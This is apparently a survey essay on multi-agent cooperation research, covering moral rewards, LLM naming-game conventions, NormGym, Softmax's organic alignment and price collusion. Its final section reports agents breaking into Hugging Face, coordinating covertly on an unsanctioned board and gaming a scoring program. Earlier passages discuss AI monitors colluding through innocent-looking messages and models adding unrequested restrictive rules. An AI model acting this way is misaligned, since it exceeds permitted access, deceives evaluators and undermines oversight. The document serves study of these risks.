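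Two LIO agents also learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but an LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner paid its partner to cooperate and then defected itself. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player −1, mutual defection gives each −2, a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. A payment of 1.5 would leave both players at −1.5, which is better for both than mutual defection. A payment of 1.1 would also keep the partner cooperating, but would leave it with −1.9 and the payer with −1.1, which is another form of extortion. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from misusing payments, and their agents cannot refuse them.

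### Moral rewards for language models

Developers can also put moral rules into a language model's reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small model, Gemma-2-2B, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two ethical traditions:

- **Deontological:** The model receives a penalty if it defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round.
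- **Utilitarian:** The model receives the sum of both players' payoffs.

The utilitarian reward is the summed reward from the start of this section, and it has the same weakness against a defector. The deontological rule does not penalize defecting against a defector, so the model can protect itself.

The researchers then tested the models on four other two-player games. *Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents*, a workshop abstract on the same approach, reports that "certain moral strategies" carried over to several games. The utilitarian model had learned to always cooperate instead of working out which action would raise the players' total payoff, so it chose the wrong action in a game where that total is highest when both players defect.

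*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to show that the models had learned general moral principles, and proposes rewarding the model's reasoning. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes GPT-4o on example decisions calculated from a "rational" or a "moral" formula, without using reinforcement learning. The two resulting models behaved clearly differently, but both sometimes chose actions that did not fit their stated beliefs about the other player.

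A later study, *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026), trained larger models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma and tested whether the training transferred to short stories involving moral choices, which are much less like the game. With moral rewards, the largest model (27 billion parameters) kept to ethical choices much more consistently under adversarial pressure. Training on the game's payoffs alone brought almost no improvement, so the gain seems to have come from the moral reward. Rewarding moral reasoning worked about as well as rewarding moral actions. But with either reward, accuracy on a separate ethics test fell from 78% to 66.5%.

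Models also differ in how readily they cooperate before any such training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that in a prisoner's dilemma with a moral framing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were relatively cooperative, while DeepSeek-R1 consistently defected whatever its opponent did. The effect of a moral reward may therefore depend on the starting model.

### Built-in and emergent cooperation

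If an agent's reward already includes fairness or its partner's payoff, its cooperation doesn't show that varied social worlds produce cooperation, because the designer supplied the motive. Hughes and colleagues object similarly to rewarding agents for the sum of everyone's rewards, which they think leaves unexplained how individuals become altruistic. The objection also applies in part to their own penalties for inequality.

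One reply is that people do not start out purely selfish either. Many dislike unequal outcomes, and evolution may have favored a sense of fairness because it helped sustain cooperation. A designer who adds guilt to an agent's reward would then be doing part of what evolution did for people. The agent still has to learn how to respond to the guilt, such as when to clean the river.

This is a good defense of built-in motives as an engineering method, but it does not show that training would produce them. A designer can add a motive that would not survive the competition with other motives that evolved ones faced. In the prisoner's dilemma, two guilty agents earn 3 each, but a selfish agent earns 5 from every guilty agent that cooperates with it. If agents that earned more left more copies, guilt would tend to disappear unless something like reciprocity or punishment protected it. The designer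 also has to choose a motive that suits the game, since guilt did little in Harvest and envy did not help in Cleanup. Evolution also cannot fully explain people's sense of fairness, because their discomfort at having more than others varies between cultures.

The methods also differ in how much of the desired behavior they specify. Summed and moral rewards specify much of it, while influence rewards and ELIGN specify only a general tendency that the designer expects to help. Yang and colleagues' agents pursue their own game rewards, but the designer gives them a way to reward each other and a method for predicting how these rewards change what others learn. Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate in mixed groups with no social reward, which is better evidence that cooperation can emerge, though only in one simple game.

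A direct test would let the motives evolve. A population could start with many weights for envy and guilt, including zero, and the agents that earned the most in the game would leave the most copies. If the weights stayed above zero across many games, that would support the comparison with evolution. Yang and colleagues mention earlier work that evolved intrinsic rewards from agents' performance, but in 2018 Hughes and colleagues still considered it an open question whether inequity aversion would evolve this way.

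## How norms form and are learned

Agents can change which behavior earns the most reward by penalizing each other, even if the designer leaves the reward function alone. Suppose the customers in a café line up to the left of the counter because each expects the others to. This convention becomes a norm if they also scold anyone who lines up on the right. A newcomer then has to infer what is allowed from the line and the scolding. A group can settle on a convention that nobody enforces, or enforce a norm that a newcomer never learns, though researchers often discuss convention, enforcement and learning together as "norm formation".

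### Conventions among language models

Agents trained by reinforcement learning settle on private conventions as their weights change. Language models can do it with fixed weights, using only what they remember of a game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 copies of a model play the naming game:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
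2. Each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ.
4. Each agent's prompt shows the results of its last five meetings.

Two agents choosing at random match one time in ten, for an average of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points. The prompt describes a game with one other player and never mentions a group, so no agent has a reason to aim for wider agreement.

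All four models tested (three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) nevertheless agreed on a single letter. All but Llama 2, the oldest, did so within 15 rounds. A round contains enough meetings for each agent to take part at least once on average. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, in about as many rounds, and so did groups choosing from 26 letters.

Agreement is not very surprising, since a simple mathematical model of agents that remember past plays also predicts it. But in that model every letter is equally likely to become the norm, while the language models favored some letters. Individual preferences explain part of this. For example, when agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A from the start. But groups also favored particular letters when individual agents had no initial preference, an effect the researchers called collective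 bias.

They traced how this happened in Llama 3.1 when the only choices were Q and M. With an empty memory, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. After one meeting, it nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched to its partner's letter if they had differed, which still favored neither letter. A preference for M appeared after two mismatches. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, but an agent with the same history with the letters swapped chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Across the most likely histories, M's share was now 56.3%. Testing one agent with an empty memory would have missed this small lead, which tends to grow because agents keep letters that match.

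Larger groups made the outcome more predictable. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words for every possible memory, which let them simulate large groups without running the models each time. When copies of GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing one agent or a small group may therefore not predict what a large group will do. The words were only labels to match, so the results do not reveal an attitude toward the people they describe.

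### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how stable the conventions were by starting groups in full agreement and adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% figure represents a single agent in a group of 48, and 67% is a majority. Laboratory experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. Llama 3.1 abandoned its less favored letter even without committed agents.

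In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the recorded choices to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents in which each could meet only its neighbors. The sparsest networks took up to twelve times as long to agree. In a network where a few agents had far more neighbors than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they had the most neighbors, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest. An attacker who knows which agents talk to each other could therefore succeed with far fewer agents.

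### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that these conventions may not have emerged from the interaction. They argue that the program itself narrows agents' options to the last word that matched, so repeating that word is trivial. Their main objection is that the models may have been reproducing published findings about such games from their training data. When they showed the prompt to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the matched word as the best move after a match. Many, though fewer, also predicted that the game would converge.

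In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that keeping a successful word can hinder wider agreement, because different pairs succeed with different words. When they asked models about the prompt, every answer assumed a single opponent. Models that rigidly applied the best strategy for a single-opponent game would each stick to their first successful word, and the group would never agree.

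The reply is convincing about collective bias, because general knowledge of coordination games gives a model no reason to favor M over Q after two mismatches. It is less convincing about committed minorities, which Flint Ashery and colleagues also cite as evidence against recall. A model that had learned from its training data to match its recent partners would also switch once enough of them used the other letter. Much of the tendency to agree may therefore come from training data, even if the choice of letter depends on the interaction.

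### Who pays for enforcement

Nobody in the naming game gains by using the wrong letter, so the convention needs no enforcement. A limit on fishing does, because each fisher gains by exceeding it. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied this problem with a shared resource that regrows between rounds. If R is what remains after the harvest, K the most the environment can hold and r the growth rate, the regrowth is

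rR(1 − R/K)

Suppose K is 1,000, r is 0.4 and 500 fish remain. The stock grows by 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100, so ten agents can each take 10 per round without reducing it. An agent that takes 15 keeps the 5 extra fish, while the whole group bears the loss.

Agents can also inspect and fine each other. In the version with simple programmed agents, each agent picks another at random, inspects it with some probability, and fines it with some probability if it took more than the limit. If both probabilities are 0.5, an agent that breaks the limit has about a 22% chance of being fined, so a fine of 30 costs it 6.7 on average, more than the 5 it gains.

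But punishing also lowers the punisher's own payoff, and an agent that leaves it to others avoids that loss. The programmed agents sometimes copy peers with higher payoffs, so the habit of not monitoring can spread. This is less of a problem when nearly everyone obeys the limit, because punishment is then rarely needed. When Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment in round 15, cooperation faded.

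They then replaced the programmed agents with language models and did not tell them how actions led to payoffs, partly to stop the models from recalling a known strategy, a concern Barrie and Törnberg also raised. The models had to learn from their own results and from what happened to others. In each round, they proposed rules in plain language, voted on them, and judged for themselves whether anyone deserved punishment. The researchers tested the models under plentiful and scarce resources, with altruistic and selfish starting strategies. They report that models differed systematically in how well they formed norms and sustained cooperation.

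Hiding the payoffs makes recall harder but does not rule it out, because overuse of a shared resource is a textbook problem. These norms also arose differently from the letters in the naming game, because the group voted for an explicit rule. The experiment is therefore more about how agents revise and enforce an announced rule than about how an unspoken one develops.

### Silly rules and public sanctions

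A rule can help a group even if what it forbids is harmless. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such arbitrary but enforced norms "silly rules", a term it takes from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) and Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022). It cites both studies for the claim that silly rules can support coordination and enforcement.

Rules against harmless behavior may help agents learn to enforce important norms by giving them more practice at punishing violations. Suppose agents need to punish 200 violations before they do it reliably, and an important norm is broken once in every 1,000 steps. Learning would take 200,000 steps. If the group also bans a harmless color of hat, and someone breaks that rule nine times in every 1,000 steps, the two rules together give agents 200 violations to punish in 20,000 steps. The extra practice helps only if punishing someone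 for a hat takes the same skills as punishing a more serious violation.

Silly rules can also help a newcomer learn whether a group enforces its rules. After seeing five people scolded for their hats, the newcomer can infer that it does, without waiting for someone to break an important rule.

In both cases, other agents need to see the sanctions. A public sanction, such as a fine, can teach bystanders as well as the offender, but only if they can connect it to what the offender did. In 2023, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues described an agent that learns norms from public sanctions. Li and colleagues cite their work as evidence that sanctions can have social benefits without a central authority.

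### Reputation

Reputation can reduce how much reward agents give up to enforce a norm, because they can refuse to cooperate with a defector instead of sacrificing some of their own reward to fine it. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports preliminary results from 500 agents trained by Q-learning. Random pairs play a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and each agent sees its own reputation and its partner's. A central program then gives each agent a good or bad reputation, based on what it did and on its partner's reputation.

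| Rule for judging agents | What earns a good reputation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Cooperating with a good partner or defecting against a bad one | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Anything except defecting against a good partner | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Cooperating with any partner | Mutual defection |
| Shunning | Cooperating with a good partner, and nothing else | Mutual defection |
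| All Bad | Nothing | Mutual defection |

Image Score penalizes agents for enforcing it, because an agent that refuses to cooperate with a defector loses its own good reputation.

Shunning has a different problem, because rare mistakes gradually destroy most good reputations. Suppose every agent tries to cooperate with partners who have good reputations and defect against those with bad ones, but makes a mistake 1% of the time. Under Stern Judging, an agent that acts correctly earns a good reputation whoever its partner is, so 99% of agents have a good reputation after each round. Under Shunning, the agent's partner must also have a good reputation. The share of agents with good reputations therefore shrinks by 1% each round and falls to about 37% after 100 rounds. Q-learning agents try random moves as they explore, so they can't avoid some mistakes.

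Under the two successful rules, cooperation spread quickly once enough agents based their choices on reputation, and fewer such agents were needed under Stern Judging. The results also depended on the learning algorithm. These agents had an easier task than most groups, because the program assigned everyone's reputation by the same rule and all reputations were visible. Chiva Gil plans to test agents that pass on gossip, which may be wrong or dishonest.

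The comparison may also help explain why reputation worked so poorly for the language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested. Those models had records of past actions but no agreed rule for judging them. If one model treats a past defection as justified punishment and another treats it as selfishness, the record will not give them a clear reason to cooperate.

### NormGym

An agent that joins an established group has to learn the norm from what it can observe. Li and colleagues built NormGym to test this with norms that a model could not know in advance. A newcomer enters a simulated café and has to complete two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Everyone in the café follows a hidden norm except one background agent, so the newcomer can observe violations. NormGym has 50 possible norms in four families.

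| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the right-hand door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The line at the counter must zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Each shirt color has its own seating area |

Agents are always physically able to break a norm. An agent that does so gets a red X that everyone can see for one step, and it loses 20 points, as much as it earns for completing both goals. The newcomer has 200 steps to interact with the group. At each step, it chooses a move and writes down what it thinks the norm is.

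The agent then applies its final belief, which it can no longer revise, in three new episodes in the café and three in a different setting, such as a bank or library. The researchers designed each test so that the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm, which prevents an agent from complying by luck when it takes that route. Joint success requires completing both goals without a single violation. Task success is the average share of goals completed, whether or not the agent broke the norm.

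| Player | Joint success, café | Joint success, new setting | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's main difficulty was working out the norm, since its joint success more than doubled when it was told the norm. The small drop in new settings suggests the models had usually learned something more general than a safe route through the café. Four smaller open models had joint success of 3.3% or less in the café.

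The human figure in the table is the best result for each norm, so it shows that the tasks are solvable but not how well people usually do. Fifty participants each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. If each person had a 50% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed about 94% of the time.

To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just copying the other agents, Li and colleagues retested it on eight norms on which it had succeeded every time. They gave all the background agents an irrelevant habit, such as always using the same door. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which both banned a door. In one, the background agents' habit of pausing led it to infer rules about lining up and giving way.

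The models also tended to infer extra rules. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 43% of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs were not part of the norm. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described how to line up but added an exit route and areas to keep out of. Extra rules can prevent violations, but they could also make an assistant unnecessarily restrictive in a real workplace.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

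The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent penalized, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents were forbidden to move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model gave up the belief only when it was penalized itself at step 96. NormGym penalizes every violation immediately, so a single unpunished move should have been enough to reject the belief.

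The stronger models improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, even though they still broke norms and received penalties. People, by contrast, reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on others' experience and their own.

The prompt format may account for some of this difference. The written record of past steps included the model's own penalties, but other agents' penalties appeared only as red marks in the current image, so the model could remember one later only if it had mentioned it in its reasoning or belief. Recording everyone's penalties in the same way would show how much of the problem lies in the model's reasoning.

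Penalties alone also worked poorly for teaching norms to small networks trained from scratch. Li and colleagues trained a separate Q-learning agent on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one type of network completed all its goals in the café, but joint success was 6.7%. With penalties, task success fell to 10.7%, while joint success rose only to 8.0%. The agents waited on about 55% of steps, possibly because they could not work out what the group forbade and learned that doing nothing was safest.

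### Training a model to learn norms

Li and colleagues also tried to teach norm learning to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. They trained on 33 norms and held out 17 others from the same four families, with a separate training run for each family. They tried four training exercises:

- **Norm selection:** Read a record of an episode and pick the norm from a list.
- **Compliant action:** Choose a permitted move that makes progress toward the goal.
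- **Norm judgment:** Decide whether another agent's move breaks the norm.
- **Action and judgment:** Practice the previous two exercises together.

The trained models then went through the full NormGym procedure in the café with the held-out norms.

| Training | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Action and judgment | 44.1% | 13.7% |
| Compliant action | 43.1% | 2.0% |
| Norm selection | 33.3% | 3.9% |
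| Norm judgment | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| None | 23.5% | 0.0% |

The 13.7% figure is 7 successes out of 51 episodes, with three episodes for each of 17 norms. The model trained on both exercises had learned them fairly well. On held-out norms, it judged other agents' moves correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the untrained model. But although it could judge moves when asked, it did not use the same evidence on its own during interaction, and its beliefs still barely changed after it saw other agents comply or receive penalties.

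It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the exercises, because some of it may have come from earlier imitation training. Before every exercise except norm judgment, the model learned to imitate successful, violation-free play on the training norms. The model trained only on norm judgment skipped this step, and its scores in the full test did not improve.

These results are weak evidence about larger models, which Li and colleagues did not train. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model completed less than a quarter of its goals, so part of its problem was getting around the café. Claude Opus 5 reached 55.3% without this training. It might benefit more from the training than the smaller model did, or it might still ignore others' experience.

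The experiments also did not test live training among other learners. The model trained on recorded moments, including some from its own play, and received a reward for one response at a time. The reward did not depend on what happened later in the episode, so the model had no direct incentive to spend a few steps watching before it acted. The other agents followed fixed programs and could not change how they enforced a norm. Rewarding a model over whole episodes, each with unfamiliar norms, would test the broader proposal more directly.

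### Useless and harmful norms

A norm can persist without doing any good, because an agent's incentive to comply depends on the sanction, not on what the norm achieves. Suppose obeying a norm reduces an agent's reward by 1, and breaking it brings a fine of 5 with a probability of 0.3. The expected fine is 1.5, so a self-interested agent obeys whatever the norm requires. If the norm is to clean a river and each act of cleaning adds 3 to others' rewards, the group gains 2 each time an agent complies. If the norm is to wear a green hat, the group loses 1, unless the rule has indirect benefits such as practice at enforcement. If the norm is to dump waste that reduces others' rewards by 3, the group loses 4.

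Changing a bad norm may also be harder than changing a convention in the naming game. Committed agents in that game lost points when their letters did not match, but no one fined them for dissenting. If others punish dissent, each dissenter loses more, and an agent that stops punishing dissenters may be punished too.

NormGym measures whether a model can learn and follow norms, but does not test whether it can judge which norms it should follow. Several of its allocation norms assign doors or seats by social group, and one allows only members of the same group to share an area. These rules are arbitrary in a simulated café, but similar rules among people could be discriminatory. A model that always obeyed them would get a perfect score. Testing judgment would require communities in which some norms harm members, and scoring that does not reward obeying those norms.

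## Whether agents that cooperate with each other cooperate with people

The café in NormGym contained only agents, as did most of the environments in which researchers have trained agents to cooperate. For such training to make AI safe, agents that learn to cooperate with each other must also cooperate with people, including people who are not part of the game.

### Organic alignment

Softmax makes the most ambitious case that agents that cooperate with each other will also cooperate with people. Emmett Shear, the founder of Twitch and a former interim CEO of OpenAI, started the company with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. Softmax's *Align to flourish* argues that liver and muscle cells do different work but both depend on the body and share the deeper goal of keeping it healthy. Softmax calls this organic alignment, which arises when individuals depend on each other and come to share the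 goal that the whole group should flourish. The company sees the same process in animal packs, families and nations.

Softmax contrasts organic alignment with hierarchical alignment, which means making an AI system obey a person or a set of rules. That works until the person or the rules are wrong, which Softmax thinks becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter, so control would become less effective as AI gets stronger. An organically aligned agent would keep learning its role from the agents around it, and would get better at this as it became smarter. According to a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*, Shear wants AI systems that care about people and can refuse harmful requests.

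The company plans to get there in stages:

1. Train agents by reinforcement learning, in simple game-like worlds, to align with each other in small groups.
2. Treat each aligned group as a larger agent, and use the behavior of these larger agents as the training ground for more capable ones.
3. Repeat the cycle until the agents are complex enough to enter into organic alignment with humans.

*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) explains why Softmax thinks language models also need this kind of practice. It discusses a popular online poll in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise only those who pressed red live. Pressing red guarantees survival, so it looks like the rational choice. But if 490 of 1,000 people press blue, those 490 die, whereas 510 blue votes would save everyone. The best choice depends on what everyone else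 will do.

When Agarwal compared models, those that answered quickly often chose blue, and those that reasoned at length more often chose red. He considers the results inconclusive because small changes in wording can change a model's answer. He attributes the pattern to training on math and code, which teaches a model to find the best action while treating everything else as fixed. Models had already read plenty of code, but they became reliable programmers only after developers trained them on programs that could be run and checked. Agarwal expects social reasoning to need direct training too, and proposes rewarding models for reasoning well about other reasoners and keeping cooperation stable.

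### Games, essays and missing measurements

In Cogs vs Clips, Softmax's first benchmark game, agents called Cogs gather resources, manage energy and defend their colony against a hostile swarm, the Clips. The Cogs can communicate only by moving and showing simple symbols, and the whole team receives one score. *The alignment league benchmark* describes how Softmax forms teams at random from separately built agents. If teams with a particular agent average 60 points and teams without it average 50, that agent is probably a good teammate. Random teams also make it harder for agents to succeed with private conventions, which hurt their performance in Overcooked.

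But a high score shows only that an agent helps its own team win. Teammates have no conflict of interest, as in Capture the Flag, and the only outsiders are enemies. Softmax has announced that later games will include people and require agents to develop shared goals and values instead of receiving them.

By August 2026 Softmax's site listed 44 games, including several in which players bargain, vote or bluff. People can enter their own coding agents in public leagues. Softmax claims that the cooperation and negotiation skills agents learn in these games carry over to the real world, but its home page gives no measurements to support this. *Alignment first, intelligence later*, by a self-described friend of the company who has received research funding from it, reports that agents in the simulations tend to discover stable roles and align toward a "greater whole". Even if a controlled experiment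 confirmed this about how agents behave with each other, it would not show that they cooperate with people.

The company's other publications are mainly essays. In October 2026 Bloomin and Shear added *Origins of Trust*. Its premise, according to Softmax's *Essays and research*, is that every alignment plan ends with AI systems that people trust, and that there are two theories of where this trust comes from. Organic alignment still lacks the evidence that would earn this trust. Softmax has published the games and the plan, but its mission and benchmark pages report no experiment in which agents that learned to align with each other went on to treat people well.

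### Who belongs to the group

Biology gives Softmax's argument mixed support. The cells of a body cooperate with each other but attack what they do not recognize, including a transplanted organ that would save the body's life. A commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later* worries that organically aligned AI systems could similarly come to see humans as parasites rather than useful parts of the whole. In Softmax's plan, people join the group only at the last stage, after the agents have spent many rounds of training learning to recognize who belongs.

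Even if people start inside the group, the agents may stop needing them. Suppose an AI system loses 1 each round by helping people, and gains b each round from their help for as long as it keeps helping. If it stops, it receives b once more and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, helping forever returns 10(b − 1), which is more than b only if b is above about 1.11. A system that depends on people for electricity and repairs might have a b of 5, so it would gain more by helping. If machines took over that work and b fell to 1, a purely self-interested system would stop. Similarly, in Zero Sum, a battle royale for teams of two on Softmax's site, the finale sets the last surviving teammates against each other.

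Softmax could reply that an organically aligned agent has adopted the group's flourishing as its own goal, so it would keep helping even when it got nothing in return. A cell, likewise, serves the body without calculating whether the body is still worth serving. But such an agent is hard to distinguish from one that helps because it needs the others. As long as the agents depend on each other in every training world, both kinds earn the same reward, just as the corridor agents that learned "go to the apple" earned the same reward as those that learned "go right".

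A third objection is that a group whose members cooperate can still harm those outside it. Agarwal concedes this, citing slavery and factory farming as the work of humans who cooperated with each other. He also warns that in a world of many AI agents, the agents might learn to defect and hide their motives faster, or get locked into group dynamics that are hard to steer. He replies that such a world may be coming anyway, so AI systems had better learn to live in it.

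### Cancer and coups

Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail. In an exchange on Twitter, he compared its failures to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups. When one system controls everything, a single failure at the top can make the whole system fail. In an organically aligned group, every agent has to keep aligning itself and any of them can go wrong, but the others can act as an immune system. Shear considers an AI already cancerous if it tries to grow without limit and take over.

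This reply depends on whether the other agents can stop one that turns against them. Suppose a group has 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of turning against the rest in a given year. On average, about one will turn each year. If the others stop 99% of these attacks, an average of 0.01 a year will still succeed, which is ten times the failure rate of a single controlling system with the same 0.1% chance of failing. The group does better only if the others stop more than 99.9% of attacks, or if a single rogue agent does much less damage than a rogue controlling system.

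The best part of Shear's case is that many bounded agents would probably each do less damage. This point weakens if one agent can copy itself widely or build a weapon before the others notice. It also assumes that agents fail independently. If they share the same training, they may fail together, and the immune system would then fail too. Because Shear's answer combines alignment with defense, supporting it would require evidence that groups can detect and contain their own defectors, as well as evidence that agents cooperate.

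### Price collusion

Economists have already measured a case in which learning agents cooperate at other people's expense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs sell competing products and set prices over and over. Each unit cost 1 to make. In their standard market, seller i's sales at price pᵢ were

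qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σⱼ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

where the sum covers both sellers. This formula gives the following results for two kinds of pricing. The customers' gain is the value of what they buy, minus what they pay.

| | Sellers compete | Sellers maximize joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Profit of each seller | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Total gain of customers | 0.72 | 0.33 |

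The sellers face a social dilemma. Both do better if both charge 1.92, but each can gain in the short run by undercutting the other. Solving the dilemma gives the two sellers 0.23 more in total and leaves their customers 0.39 worse off.

The programs could not send messages, and nobody had told them to collude, but they typically earned profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the joint maximum. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish defection and then resume cooperating, much as tit-for-tat does.

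Language models can do this without any training on the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in a market of the same form. Each model received past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans to consult in later rounds. The researchers prompted each model to maximize its own user's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. They tested two versions of the prompt, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were lower when the prompt included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Without the reminder, the models' plans showed more concern about starting a price war.

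GPT-4 is an old model, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current systems would collude. It does show that an agent can serve its user faithfully while cooperating with a rival and harming the public. Methods that help agents resolve social dilemmas, such as Advantage Alignment, could also make sellers better at colluding, because they raise the players' joint payoff, which does not include customers' losses.

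*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three risks: miscoordination, in which agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goals; conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should not. Collusion can occur in markets, and also in oversight, where developers use one AI system to check another's work. If the two systems collude, perhaps through messages that look innocent to people, the safeguard stops working. Better cooperation reduces the risks of miscoordination and conflict but can increase the risk of collusion.

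### Multi-agent training at OpenAI

Companies have reasons unrelated to alignment to train agents to work together. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built programs that won at poker and played the negotiation game Diplomacy, described some of this work in interviews in 2026. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together.

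Brown called this behavior very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He attributed the improvement mainly to more general and powerful models. OpenAI has not published the training environments, the rewards or a comparison with models trained alone. It is therefore unknown whether the agents share a reward, whether their interests ever conflict, or whether the reward accounts for people who are affected by the work but did not ask for it.

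OpenAI wants agents to work together mainly for speed. In September 2026 the company announced that 10,000 agents had together solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, in a few days. Brown gave less than 10% of the credit to using many agents and most of it to the underlying model. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, measures how much agents get in each other's way with a parameter λ, which is 1 when work divides perfectly. He estimates that λ is 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the usual economic model, n workers are n^λ times as fast as one, so 100 agents would be about 10 to 25 times as fast as one.

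Training for this kind of teamwork could also make agents too cooperative. Understanding AI raises the concern that agents from elsewhere on the internet might talk them into working against their own users. The unconditional cooperators in Piche and colleagues' games had the same weakness.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior, mainly between July 7 and 13. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the summary of the findings in UNDEF's *Investigación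 sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

The agents formed teams without being asked and divided the work. Some put the common effort ahead of their own chances, and agents referred to the group as a "collective" or "swarm". Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days researching together how to make the scoring program accept the cheats. The agents did very well by the standards of most cooperation benchmarks, since they shared information, specialized and accepted individual losses for the group, but that group did not include OpenAI or Hugging Face.

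*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes at least one agent that concluded another agent's activity was malicious and decided not to take part at all. The roughly 500 agents that communicated but did not join the attack are weaker evidence of restraint, because they may have stayed out for other reasons, such as running out of time.

No source shows that multi-agent training caused the attack. Understanding AI uses Brown's description to explain why the agents could organize themselves. That explanation is plausible, but skill at teamwork does not explain why they cheated. The incentive to cheat may have come from elsewhere, such as training that rewarded high scores regardless of how the agent obtained them. After the break-in, METR called for investigations into how the motives behind such incidents arise from training and deployment. The Decoder's *After Hugging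 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that Anthropic had reported similar cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat. To find the cause, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without other agents and give both the same test.

### Ability and disposition

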